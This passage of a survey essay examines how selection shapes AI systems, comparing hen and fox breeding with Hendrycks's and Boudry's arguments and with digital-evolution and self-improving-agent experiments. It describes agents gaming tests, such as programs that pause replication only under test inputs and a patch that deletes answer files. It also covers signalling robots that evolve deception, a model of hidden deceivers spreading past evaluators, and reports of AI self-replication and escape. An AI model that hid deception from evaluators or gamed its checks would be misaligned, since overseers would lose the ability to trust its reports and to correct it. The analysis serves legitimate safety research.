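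In *Evolution for Everyone* (2007), the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that Muir also bred from the single best layer in each cage, and that after six generations one cage of nine hens held only three, which had killed the other six. This is a popular account of a talk, and the 1996 paper has no such treatment, so the commercial comparison is better evidence, though both are consistent with the arithmetic.

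### Foxes selected for tameness

Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known domestication experiment in Siberia in 1959, with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut summarised the first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Staff tested each cub every month by offering it food while trying to stroke it. They did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect inheritance. They usually let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed.

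Foxes in the tamest class, which the team called elite, sought people out, whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. They made up 18% of cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% by the time Trut wrote. The same institute later bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more hostile.

The experiment is famous for side effects such as white patches, curled tails and floppy ears, but Trut's own counts show smaller effects than popular accounts describe. A white patch on the head appeared in about 12% of the tame foxes and under 1% of ordinary farm foxes. Floppy ears were rare in both groups, at 0.23% of the tame foxes and 0.17% of the farm foxes.

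Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founding stock to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Farmers there had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, and some of the supposed side effects were already present. Trut and two colleagues replied in the same journal that the Canadian foxes were very different from the tame Siberian line.

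The dispute casts most doubt on the claim that selecting for tameness also produces other traits. It casts less doubt on the claim that tameness itself responded to selection, which the aggressive line also supports. The problem Lord and colleagues raised also applies to selection among variants of one language model, because a trait found in the winners may already have been common in the founders.

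### The case that selection will make AI selfish

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will produce selfish AI agents. He calls an agent's behaviour selfish if it spreads the agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything.

He begins with three conditions for natural selection from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development meets all three. Companies run many different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy the ones that sell well.

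Hendrycks then argues that undesirable traits will help an agent spread. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The two usually behave alike, but when an undetected offence would benefit its owner, only the second agent can commit it. Over time its owner does better, and others copy the agent. He expects similar advantages for agents that seem more useful than they are, or that become so entangled in a firm's operations that no one dares switch them off.

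Altruism does evolve in nature, so Hendrycks also has to explain why the mechanisms behind it would not protect people. One is kin selection, in which animals help relatives that are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that such help can spread when

r · b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. If helping costs one offspring and gives the recipient three, it pays between full siblings (½ × 3 = 1.5) but not between cousins (⅛ × 3 ≈ 0.4). Two exact copies of an AI agent have a relatedness of 1, so any help worth more than it costs can spread between them. An agent and a person share no inherited code, so r is zero and no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection could backfire by leading AIs to favour one another over people.

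With reciprocity, an agent also gains from helping a partner only if the value of the returned favour, times the chance of getting it, exceeds what the agent gives up. Hendrycks thinks this would hold between people and AIs of similar ability, but not once AIs are far more capable. If an agent gives up 1 unit to help a person who can return only 0.5, it loses even when repayment is certain. He points out that people, likewise, rarely cooperate with ravens. A good reputation can also bring help from third parties, but he expects capable AIs to gain little from people that way too. Group selection can favour cooperation inside a group, but the most successful groups might contain no people.

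Muir's hens fit this analysis. The hens in each cage were sisters, and Muir selected or rejected each cage as a whole, so a hen that injured her neighbours made her own family line less likely to be bred. Whether an AI agent is copied depends on the welfare of the people around it only if whoever does the copying arranges that. Hendrycks is more hopeful about such arrangements, including incentives, internalised norms and institutions that let cooperators band together against exploiters.

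His discussion of kinship and reciprocity is about how kindness arises when no one selects for it. The foxes shared no recent ancestry with their keepers and had little to offer them in exchange for food, but they became friendly because Belyaev's team could recognise friendly foxes and let them breed. So the absence of kinship and reciprocity makes the outcome for AI depend more heavily on the people who do the selecting, but does not by itself make selfish AI likely.

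### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, centres on the difference between breeder and ecosystem selection. According to its abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

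They don't regard breeder control as safe either. Breeders of cattle or maize selected for traits such as milk yield or cob size, which didn't affect people's ability to control the animal or plant. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system get around its controllers. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press statement, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that a dangerous replicator need not be cleverer than its victims, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

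The foxes are an exception to that picture of breeding, because Belyaev's team selected directly for controllability. AI developers also do this when they train systems to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They want both capability and control, and we cannot tell from the biology which they will get when the two conflict.

Attempts to eradicate an evolving system can also make it harder to eradicate. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. If people delete most copies of a self-replicating program, the remaining copies will tend to be those best at hiding, and their descendants may inherit the ability. Müller and his co-authors therefore want AI reproduction to stay under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". They also propose restricting replication, handling model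 variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

Complete control seems unlikely for models whose weights are already public, because anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify them. It is also hard to distinguish a breeder from an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot act on the distinction without measurable thresholds for when a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls.

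AI could evolve faster than organisms because it could pass on acquired improvements and also borrow them from unrelated systems, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the paper's example of a language model that works out which function it needs to replicate, then finds and incorporates the code. According to the same account, Müller and his co-authors accept that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, though escape would remain possible.

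### The argument from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. They treat natural selection as a matter of degree, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a clear-cut case, offspring inherit from a few parents, copying is accurate but not perfect, variations are small, and success depends on an individual's own features. Computer viruses are a marginal case because, although some spread much better than others, most do not mutate.

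AI development differs from the clear-cut case in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can replace a whole design instead of altering it slightly. Most importantly, people who can partly foresee the results choose both the changes and the survivors. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more people direct the process with foresight, the less reason we have to expect the traits that unguided evolution produces.

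This seems right as a criticism of the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, since those conditions hold for both aggressive and tame foxes. But language-model agents often behave in ways their builders did not predict, which limits how much foresight can help.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) explains why he and Friederich compare AI development to domestication rather than blind selection. A species is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Most dogs are friendly because breeders select against biting. House cats are only partly domesticated, since many choose their own mates. AI systems are firmly domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones get built and released. Those people mostly want products that are helpful and harmless.

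Hendrycks would reply that competition pushes companies to cut corners. Boudry answers with aviation, a fiercely competitive industry that has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. He argues that even hostile governments would not want weapons that turn on their owners. The comparison works best for visible failures. A plane crash is public and investigators usually find the cause, but a customer whose AI accountant quietly hides its mistakes may never find out, and so may have no reason to avoid it.

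Boudry accepts part of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AIs ever reproduce and compete without human supervision, he thinks they could evolve a drive for dominance and resist being switched off.

### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 PNAS published a letter from Boudry and a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the letter's case at greater length. The original paper had objected that when a model's weights are public, there is no single breeder, because many users, hobbyists and competitors shape its evolution. Boudry replies that people domesticated dogs and crops in the same way, through countless separate decisions, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type.

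The paper also argued that later users could undo a company's careful selection, for instance by choosing whatever holds attention or evades filters. Boudry agrees that this could do harm but blames the people doing the choosing, much as we blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. That may be right about responsibility, but the surviving agents could still behave badly.

Boudry notes that engineers have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. The example shows that a system can be skilled without having a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves and has no means of affecting its operators, so we can't infer from it how a capable system would behave when it has tools and the people judging it can be misled.

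In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit prompting and copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. Müller and colleagues call for immediate regulation because some experts consider the collapse of society a possible outcome. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm.

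Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this principle ignores the cost of forgoing a technology, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. But he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on that policy while still disputing how close the danger is and how bad it would get. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. He admits that people drove large Ice Age animals to extinction, but says that feral AIs would face well-behaved, domesticated AIs instead of slow-witted prey. A reader of the earlier essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so escaped AIs might start out docile too.

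Both reassurances depend on domestication having worked. If the AIs that people rely on for defence only appear docile, they may not defend anyone.

### When the breeder can be fooled

If domestication means control over reproduction, then developers who choose which agents to copy are domesticating them, even when the developers are fooled or choose for bad reasons. But whether the surviving agents behave well depends on whether the developers' selection criterion matches the property they want.

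Boudry goes further in the 2025 essay and says that only blind evolution tends to produce selfishness. The hens are a counterexample. Breeders fully controlled the commercial strain's reproduction and did not want violent birds, yet in shared cages those hens killed one another far more often than Muir's did. This happened because the breeders' measure left out the harm, not because any hen deceived them.

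Boudry says that language models produce deceptive text in suitable contexts because they learned from people's writing. If so, selection for a high score can act on that tendency from the start, without a long period in the wild. The hen experiments would then be relevant to AI even if, as Boudry could argue, breeding only worsened pecking that hens had inherited from wild ancestors.

Boudry also denies that today's models truly deceive. In biology, a deceptive signal spreads because it helps the deceiver's genes spread, but fooling a user has no effect on a deployed chatbot's future copies. This is a reasonable point about a single chatbot in conversation, but it does not carry over to a population of agents that engineers copy according to their scores. If a variant gets a higher score by misleading its evaluator and passes the habit on, its deception is heritable and helps it get copied,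 which meets Boudry's conditions for a Darwinian account.

His best reply is that deception gives models no advantage, because developers retrain models they catch deceiving. He cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment tests. But scores on those tests can improve faster than the behaviour they measure.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants are deceptive, and evaluators have a 90% chance of catching each of 60 deceivers but only a 5% chance of catching each of the other 40. The evaluators remove every deceiver they catch, on average 54 from the first group and 2 from the second, which lowers the true share of deceivers from 10% to 4.7%. When they test the remaining 944 variants, the share they catch falls from 5.6% to about 0.8%. Measured deception has dropped by a factor of seven but actual deception by only about half, and 38 of the 44 remaining deceivers are hard to catch.

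Whether hidden deception then spreads depends on how much it pays. Suppose it raises a variant's number of copies by a fraction s, evaluators catch and remove it with probability d each round, and copying is exact. It gains ground on honest variants when

(1 − d)(1 + s) > 1

With a 10% advantage, hidden deceivers will spread unless evaluators catch more than about 9% of them each round. If evaluators catch only 5%, as in the example, the number of deceivers would grow by about 4.5% a round relative to honest variants. No one has good figures for s or d in real agents.

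The PNAS reply warned that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour. Boudry concedes that this is probably true, but adds that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. They did best with traits that were easy to observe. A keeper can tell that a fox is aggressive when it bites, and the fox is unlikely to be working out whether it is being tested. A capable AI agent might recognise a test and behave well only while it is being tested.

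Muir changed the unit he selected, so that an injured cage mate lowered the score that decided which hens bred. He didn't need to know how a hen's brain works to do this. Engineers could similarly score an agent on the results of everyone it affects, as long as the harm shows up in those results. Muir could count dead hens, but a false report that no one checks would not lower an agent's score.

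## Experiments with evolved programs, robots and game players

Researchers have evolved simulated creatures, robot controllers and game players since the 1990s. A fox breeder waits about a year for each new generation, but a computer can run hundreds of generations much faster, and researchers can replay exactly what the winners did. Many current worries about selecting AI agents go back to what these experiments produced.

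### Creatures that fell over and organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects some of the oddest results in the field, which researchers had for years shared by word of mouth. In one of the oldest examples, from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could travel over land. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that drove its joints, and both could change between generations. Sims selected creatures by their average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds.

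Sims's creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, although he had hoped they would evolve legs or perhaps a snake-like wriggle. Their lives were so short that the brief speed of a fall was enough to give them a good average speed. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began, and his later populations evolved to walk.

Another researcher, Krcah, ran into the problem twice. He bred creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, but some evolved into tall towers that never moved. To rule out towers, he changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores then rose nearly tenfold because creatures had evolved another way to score well without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked their foot off the ground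 and tipped over head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

The program-repairing agents in the opening section are invented, but GenProg is a real predecessor. It evolves patches for faulty software and favours those that pass the most tests. In one evaluation, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a patch that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, one variant deleted the files that held the correct answers. The scoring code then gave a perfect score to that variant and to all its rivals, though the rivals had neither earned it nor cheated.

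Charles Ofria's case is the closest to present worries about AI. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete to do it faster. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so left more copies. To isolate how organisms adapt to harmful mutations, Ofria tried to stop them from replicating any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

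Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating whenever they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, and organisms evolved that performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing, and if it passed, it could use the task freely afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism there that was about to outpace its ancestors.

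These programs had no goals and no awareness of being tested. The test deleted the fast variants that showed their speed, so the fast variants that survived were those that behaved differently in the test, at first by reacting to its inputs and later by chance. The mathematical models left open how to detect an agent that behaves well only while someone can switch it off. Ofria's organisms are a simple working example of this problem, and repeating the same test made the problem worse.

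Language-model agents have since gamed their tests in similar ways, so the pattern is not limited to old software. But a collection of striking cases can't show how often gaming happens. The editors kept about a third of the 90 stories they received, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. On the other hand, cases are underreported, because researchers who find such a bug usually fix it without writing it up. The collection also can't show how often a trick goes unnoticed, because it includes only tricks that someone noticed.

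### Unplanned solutions that worked

Some of the surprises were good. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and evolved the connections between the sensors and wheels so that the robots would drive towards a lamp. The textbook solution is for each sensor to drive the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot to the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in loops, drifting towards the lamp.

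The spinning robots coped better with small differences in hardware than the textbook design did and got stuck in corners less often, although spinning looks wasteful. They also kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook design could not correct its course quickly enough. A very large range of connection strengths produces spinning, while textbook steering needs a delicate balance. The result fits the mathematical argument that robust variants can outcompete fitter but more fragile ones, and in this case the robust variant also served the engineers better.

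The spinning robots and the falling towers scored equally well, and nobody had planned either method. Someone had to watch them move and know what they were for to tell the success from the failure.

A genuine solution can also fail outside the conditions in which it was selected. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip and on the temperature of the lab. It also relied on components with no connection to the main circuit, apparently through electromagnetic effects. Thompson had not varied the chip or the temperature during selection, so depending on them did not lower a circuit's score.

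### Robots that stopped lighting up near food

The tricks so far fooled only the experimenters. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested whether selection would also affect what agents reveal to one another. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, they put simulated robots in groups of ten in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost them for time at the poison.

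Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. The first generation had random connections between sensors, wheels and lamp, so blue light had no built-in meaning.

The researchers evolved robots for 500 generations in groups of ten, which were either all identical or all unrelated. As parents for each new generation, they chose either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots or all the robots from the best 20 of the 100 groups. They ran each combination 20 times and compared the results with runs in which the blue lights did not work.

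| Members of a group | Parents: the best individual robots | Parents: all robots from the best groups |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Lights improved foraging | Lights improved foraging |
| Unrelated | Lights made foraging worse | Lights improved foraging |

So either kinship or selection by group was enough to produce useful signals. With both, the robots lit up near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and near the poison in the other eight, and they almost always evolved the matching response to blue light. Signalling at the poison was honest but less effective, with an average score of 197 against about 260 for signalling at the food. None of the eight populations that signalled at the poison switched to signalling at the food in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal while its neighbours kept responding in the old way would have confused them, and the group would have done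 worse.

In the runs without working lights, unrelated robots selected as whole groups foraged worst of all. Floreano and colleagues attribute the differences in foraging to how efficiently each scheme selects. A group's total is a poor measure of how well any one of its ten unrelated members forages, so group selection copies weak foragers along with strong ones.

When the researchers selected unrelated robots individually, the robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. Other robots still approached blue light in 17 of the 20 runs, and the groups did worse than groups with no lights. Floreano and colleagues called this deceptive signalling and suggested that it began with early robots flashing at random. Because successful robots gathered at the food, most of the blue light would have come from there. Selection would then have favoured robots that approached blue light and,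 later, robots that flashed away from the food.

Two years later the same laboratories tested this account and found that much of the change was a loss of information in the robots' signals. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first forced unrelated robots to flash at random half the time. From about the tenth generation the robots were attracted to blue light, as expected. The researchers then let the flashing evolve. The light carried the most information about the food's location in generation 16, and that information fell steeply over the next 30 generations. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to flash near the food than near the poison. Robots that lit up while feeding drew competitors and left fewer descendants, which is enough to explain why flashing near the food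 declined.

Flashing near food never disappeared completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by flashing near food. Selection against flashing there therefore weakened as the behaviour became rarer, and mutation kept reintroducing it. Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold reduced flashing near food by a third, but the light remained just as informative because robots with fewer harmful mutations foraged better and crowded around the food more.

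After 500 generations under the same rule, the surviving robots behaved very differently from one another, so inspecting just one could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about the rest.

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller selected robots individually but varied relatedness within groups in five steps, from strangers to clones. They measured signal reliability by how well the direction of the brightest blue light predicted the direction of the food. Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did foraging performance. Relatedness made no significant difference to foraging in control runs with robots that could not see blue light, so the benefit must have come through the signals. At zero relatedness, signals were less reliable than the accidental flashing of the control robots.

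How often robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were. Populations that flashed more foraged better when the robots were clones, but worse when they were unrelated. A team that judged its agents' honesty by how much they report could therefore misjudge it.

Later experiments have mostly supported the result on kinship. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) found that whether simulated robots became altruistic depended on how closely related they were, how much helping harmed the helper and how much it benefited the recipient. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which robots collected small tokens, which one robot could push alone, and large tokens, which took several robots to push. Unrelated robots went for the small tokens,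 while related robots helped one another with the large ones to their own disadvantage. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots paired with clones helped a great deal, but robots that always met strangers helped less often than chance would predict, which means they actively avoided helping. These robots had no memory and could not return favours. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a similar result in bacteria, whose chemical signalling partly broke down when relatedness was low.

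The selection rule might protect people who rely on an AI agent's reports, though kinship can't. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) argues that, in general, a swarm does better at its user's objective when each robot's interest matches the group's. Muir's selection of whole cages also made individual interests match the group's.

### Game players and the rewards they learn from

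The robots' controllers stayed fixed during their lives, but most game-playing networks also learn. Population-based training combines the two. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg and colleagues break it into five operations, which each network repeats at its own pace:

1. *Step.* The network trains under its current settings.
2. *Evaluate.* The program measures its performance. For game players this was the score over the last ten games.
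3. *Ready.* The program checks whether the network has trained long enough since its last change, typically between one and ten million moves in the game.
4. *Exploit.* In one version, a network in the bottom 20% of the population copies the weights and settings of a random member of the top 20%. In another, it picks a random rival and copies it only if the rival's scores are better by a statistical test.
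5. *Explore.* A network that has just copied another multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws new settings at random.

The measure that decides which network is copied can differ from the one the networks train on. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two learners whose goal is to reduce a pair of numbers from 0.9 to zero. The score is 1.2 minus the sum of the squares. One learner's settings let it shrink only the first number, and the other's only the second. Alone, neither can score above about 0.39, because 0.9² = 0.81 is left over. If the weaker learner copies the better one's position every four steps, both numbers shrink and the score approaches 1.2. Most of the improvement in this example came from copying, and only a little from changing the settings.

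On a set of three-dimensional navigation and puzzle games, the method reached an average of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the same number of networks trained with fixed random settings. On six small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II, the gain was smaller, from 36% to 39%. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results. Part of the benefit came from copying the weights of networks that had made a useful discovery by chance. The copies kept the discovery, whereas they would not keep a score that was high only by luck.

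In a translation experiment, about two thirds of the gain from selection carried over to sentences that had not been used for selection. The program copied networks according to their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, on one set of sentences. On that set, the best score was 24.23, compared with 23.71 for a carefully tuned rival, a gain of 0.52 points. On the other sentences, the gain was 0.35 points. The difference may have been due to chance or a fit to the particular sentences used for selection.

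In 2019 Jaderberg and a larger team published *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* in *Science*. They used population-based training to produce agents that play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. The agents saw only the screen and the game's points, and trained by playing with and against one another on randomly generated maps.

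A win or loss at the end of a match gives a learner little information. Each agent therefore had an internal reward, its own set of values for events such as picking up a flag or hitting an opponent. Ordinary learning changed the agent's play to earn more of this reward. On a slower timescale, the program replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more often, including their internal rewards. Selection depended only on winning, but each agent learned to pursue a mixture of other things that had tended to accompany winning. Sotala describes the relationship between human desires and genetic fitness in much the same way.

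The team then held a tournament with 40 human players, none of whom had taken part in the training. The agents won more often than strong human players did, both as opponents and as teammates. Surveyed participants rated the agents as more collaborative than their human teammates. This is good evidence that the agents generalise to unfamiliar partners. But teammates in this game always win or lose together, so the tournament did not test whether an agent would desert its partner when it could benefit from doing so.

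### Evolving a motive to cooperate

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues studied the harder case, in which helping the group leaves the helper worse off. In one of their games, Cleanup, five players earn rewards by eating apples. The apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and a player who cleans it earns nothing for the work.

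Suppose a cleaner makes 20 extra apples grow, which the five players share equally, but gives up 8 apples it could have picked in the meantime. It ends up 4 apples worse off than if it had stayed in the orchard, while the group gains 12. These figures are invented, but the game has this structure.

As in Capture the Flag, players learned how to behave while evolution shaped what they found rewarding. Each player had a small reward network that could make it value how the other players were doing as well as its own apples. When Wang and colleagues grouped players at random and copied those with the highest individual earnings, cooperation did not develop. A player whose reward network led it to clean the river earned less than those who stayed behind, so that network was copied less often.

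They solved this by selecting the two parts separately. They still used each player's own earnings to choose which of the networks that controlled behaviour to copy. But all five players in a game now shared one reward network, drawn from a separate population, and the researchers used the group's total earnings to choose which reward networks to copy. In the invented example, a motive to clean previously lost 4 apples in the contest that decided its survival, but now gains 12. Groups selected in this way did learn to cooperate and earned far more in total.

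This result agrees with the one from the signalling robots, although the design doesn't separate the two causes that Floreano and colleagues varied independently. Sharing a reward network gives the players similar motives, and selection by group total makes those motives advantageous. Because every player has the shared motives, the experiment doesn't show how such players would do among selfish ones.

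### Unfamiliar partners

An agent can be cooperative in its own population and still be a bad partner elsewhere. In the populations that signalled at the food, robots approached blue light. If one of those robots joined a group that signalled at the poison, it would approach the poison, even though every robot signalled honestly by the standards of its own group.

Melting Pot, a set of tests that Joel Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, was a response to this problem. A team can train its agents on a game for as long as it likes, but it then has to test them in the same game with players they have never met. In *resident* mode, most of the players are copies of the agent under test and the rest are strangers. This shows whether the agent's way of cooperating still works when some players behave differently. In *visitor* mode, most of the players are strangers, and the copies have to fit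 in with their habits. Leibo and colleagues built more than 80 such tests and found weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not revealed.

The same approach has since reached language-model agents through the Concordia contest, held in 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of social situation, all played out in text:

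- friends who each prefer a different pub but want to go together;
- merchants who haggle over prices;
- workers who must decide whether to strike;
- villages that need an alliance against raiders;
- contestants in a reality show built from classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the scaffolds they wrote around it. During development, the teams tested their agents on public scenarios and saw the scores. The organisers then ran the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and partners. They designed most of these so that an agent could do well only by finding gains it could share with others, and included a few uncooperative partners to see whether the agents would adapt.

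The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best possible). Scores varied widely between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

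Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios. Smith and colleagues accept that the teams may have overfitted their agents to these public scenarios. If so, people revising agents by hand ran into the same problem as automated selection, and the low average does not show the limit of how well language models can cooperate. Gemma 2 is also small and old by current standards, and it sometimes produced output unrelated to the task. The scores therefore do not reliably predict how today's stronger models would behave with the same partners.

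The analysis of what separated high-ranked agents from low-ranked ones may be more reliable. The lowest-ranked agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, while the top agents improved on the baseline mainly in persuasion. Engineers who copied the winners of such a contest would probably be selecting for persuasiveness. An agent can use true or false claims to persuade a partner to cooperate, and a score based on the outcome would reward both.

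## Language-model agents and programs selected by a score

The teams in the Concordia contest rewrote their agents by hand between rounds of testing. Several research groups have instead used a language model, which proposes a change, tests the result and builds on the versions that score well. Most of this work selects for coding ability, because a program can check code automatically and with little compute.

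### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test score. Their system starts with one coding agent, a simple scaffold around a language model whose weights never change, and repeats five steps:

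1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well it goes on to larger sets, up to 200 tasks in one of the experiments.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

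The score plays no part in the last step, so a poor agent that works stays in the archive for good. About half of the children in the main experiment passed this check. Survival therefore shows only that an agent can edit code, and the score matters in the choice of parents. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

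and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be picked. This keeps the search from exhausting itself on one early success.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot. The successful changes were ordinary engineering, such as viewing and replacing a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

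Three cut-down versions of the method scored lower on SWE-bench. The version that always branched from the top scorer reached 39.7%, the one in which the original agent wrote every change reached 39.0%, and the one that had no archive and kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%. Part of the full method's lead may come from extra spending, since a full run cost about $22,000 and each of the last two versions cost about $10,000.

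### How far the gains carried over

The Polyglot result shows why a selected agent should be tested again on new tasks. The 38% comes from the 50 tasks that guided the selection. The same agent solved 30.7% of the full benchmark of 225 tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original. If it again solved 38% of the 50, it solved about 29% of the other 175. The gain on new tasks would then be about 14 percentage points instead of 24, which still doubles the original score.

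Zhang and colleagues also moved the evolved scaffolds to other language models and to the other benchmark.

| Test after selection | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent, now running on o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, now running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot agent, now running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot agent, now running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
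| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

These results vary greatly in how well they support the paper's claim of general improvement. The Polyglot agent gained about three tasks out of 225 on each new model, which could easily be noise. It had evolved on o3-mini, and its new tools may mostly have made up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have. The SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot is the strongest evidence in the table, since no Polyglot task had influenced its selection. In a further test, agents evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as agents evolved on exercises in all the languages.

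The SWE-bench scores are less reliable because the model that proposed improvements saw the benchmark's private tests and the results, so it could have suggested changes that fitted those particular tests. The agents themselves never saw the tests while they worked. Zhang and colleagues told the model to avoid fixes specific to one task, read through the logs and code changes, and found no sign of memorised answers.

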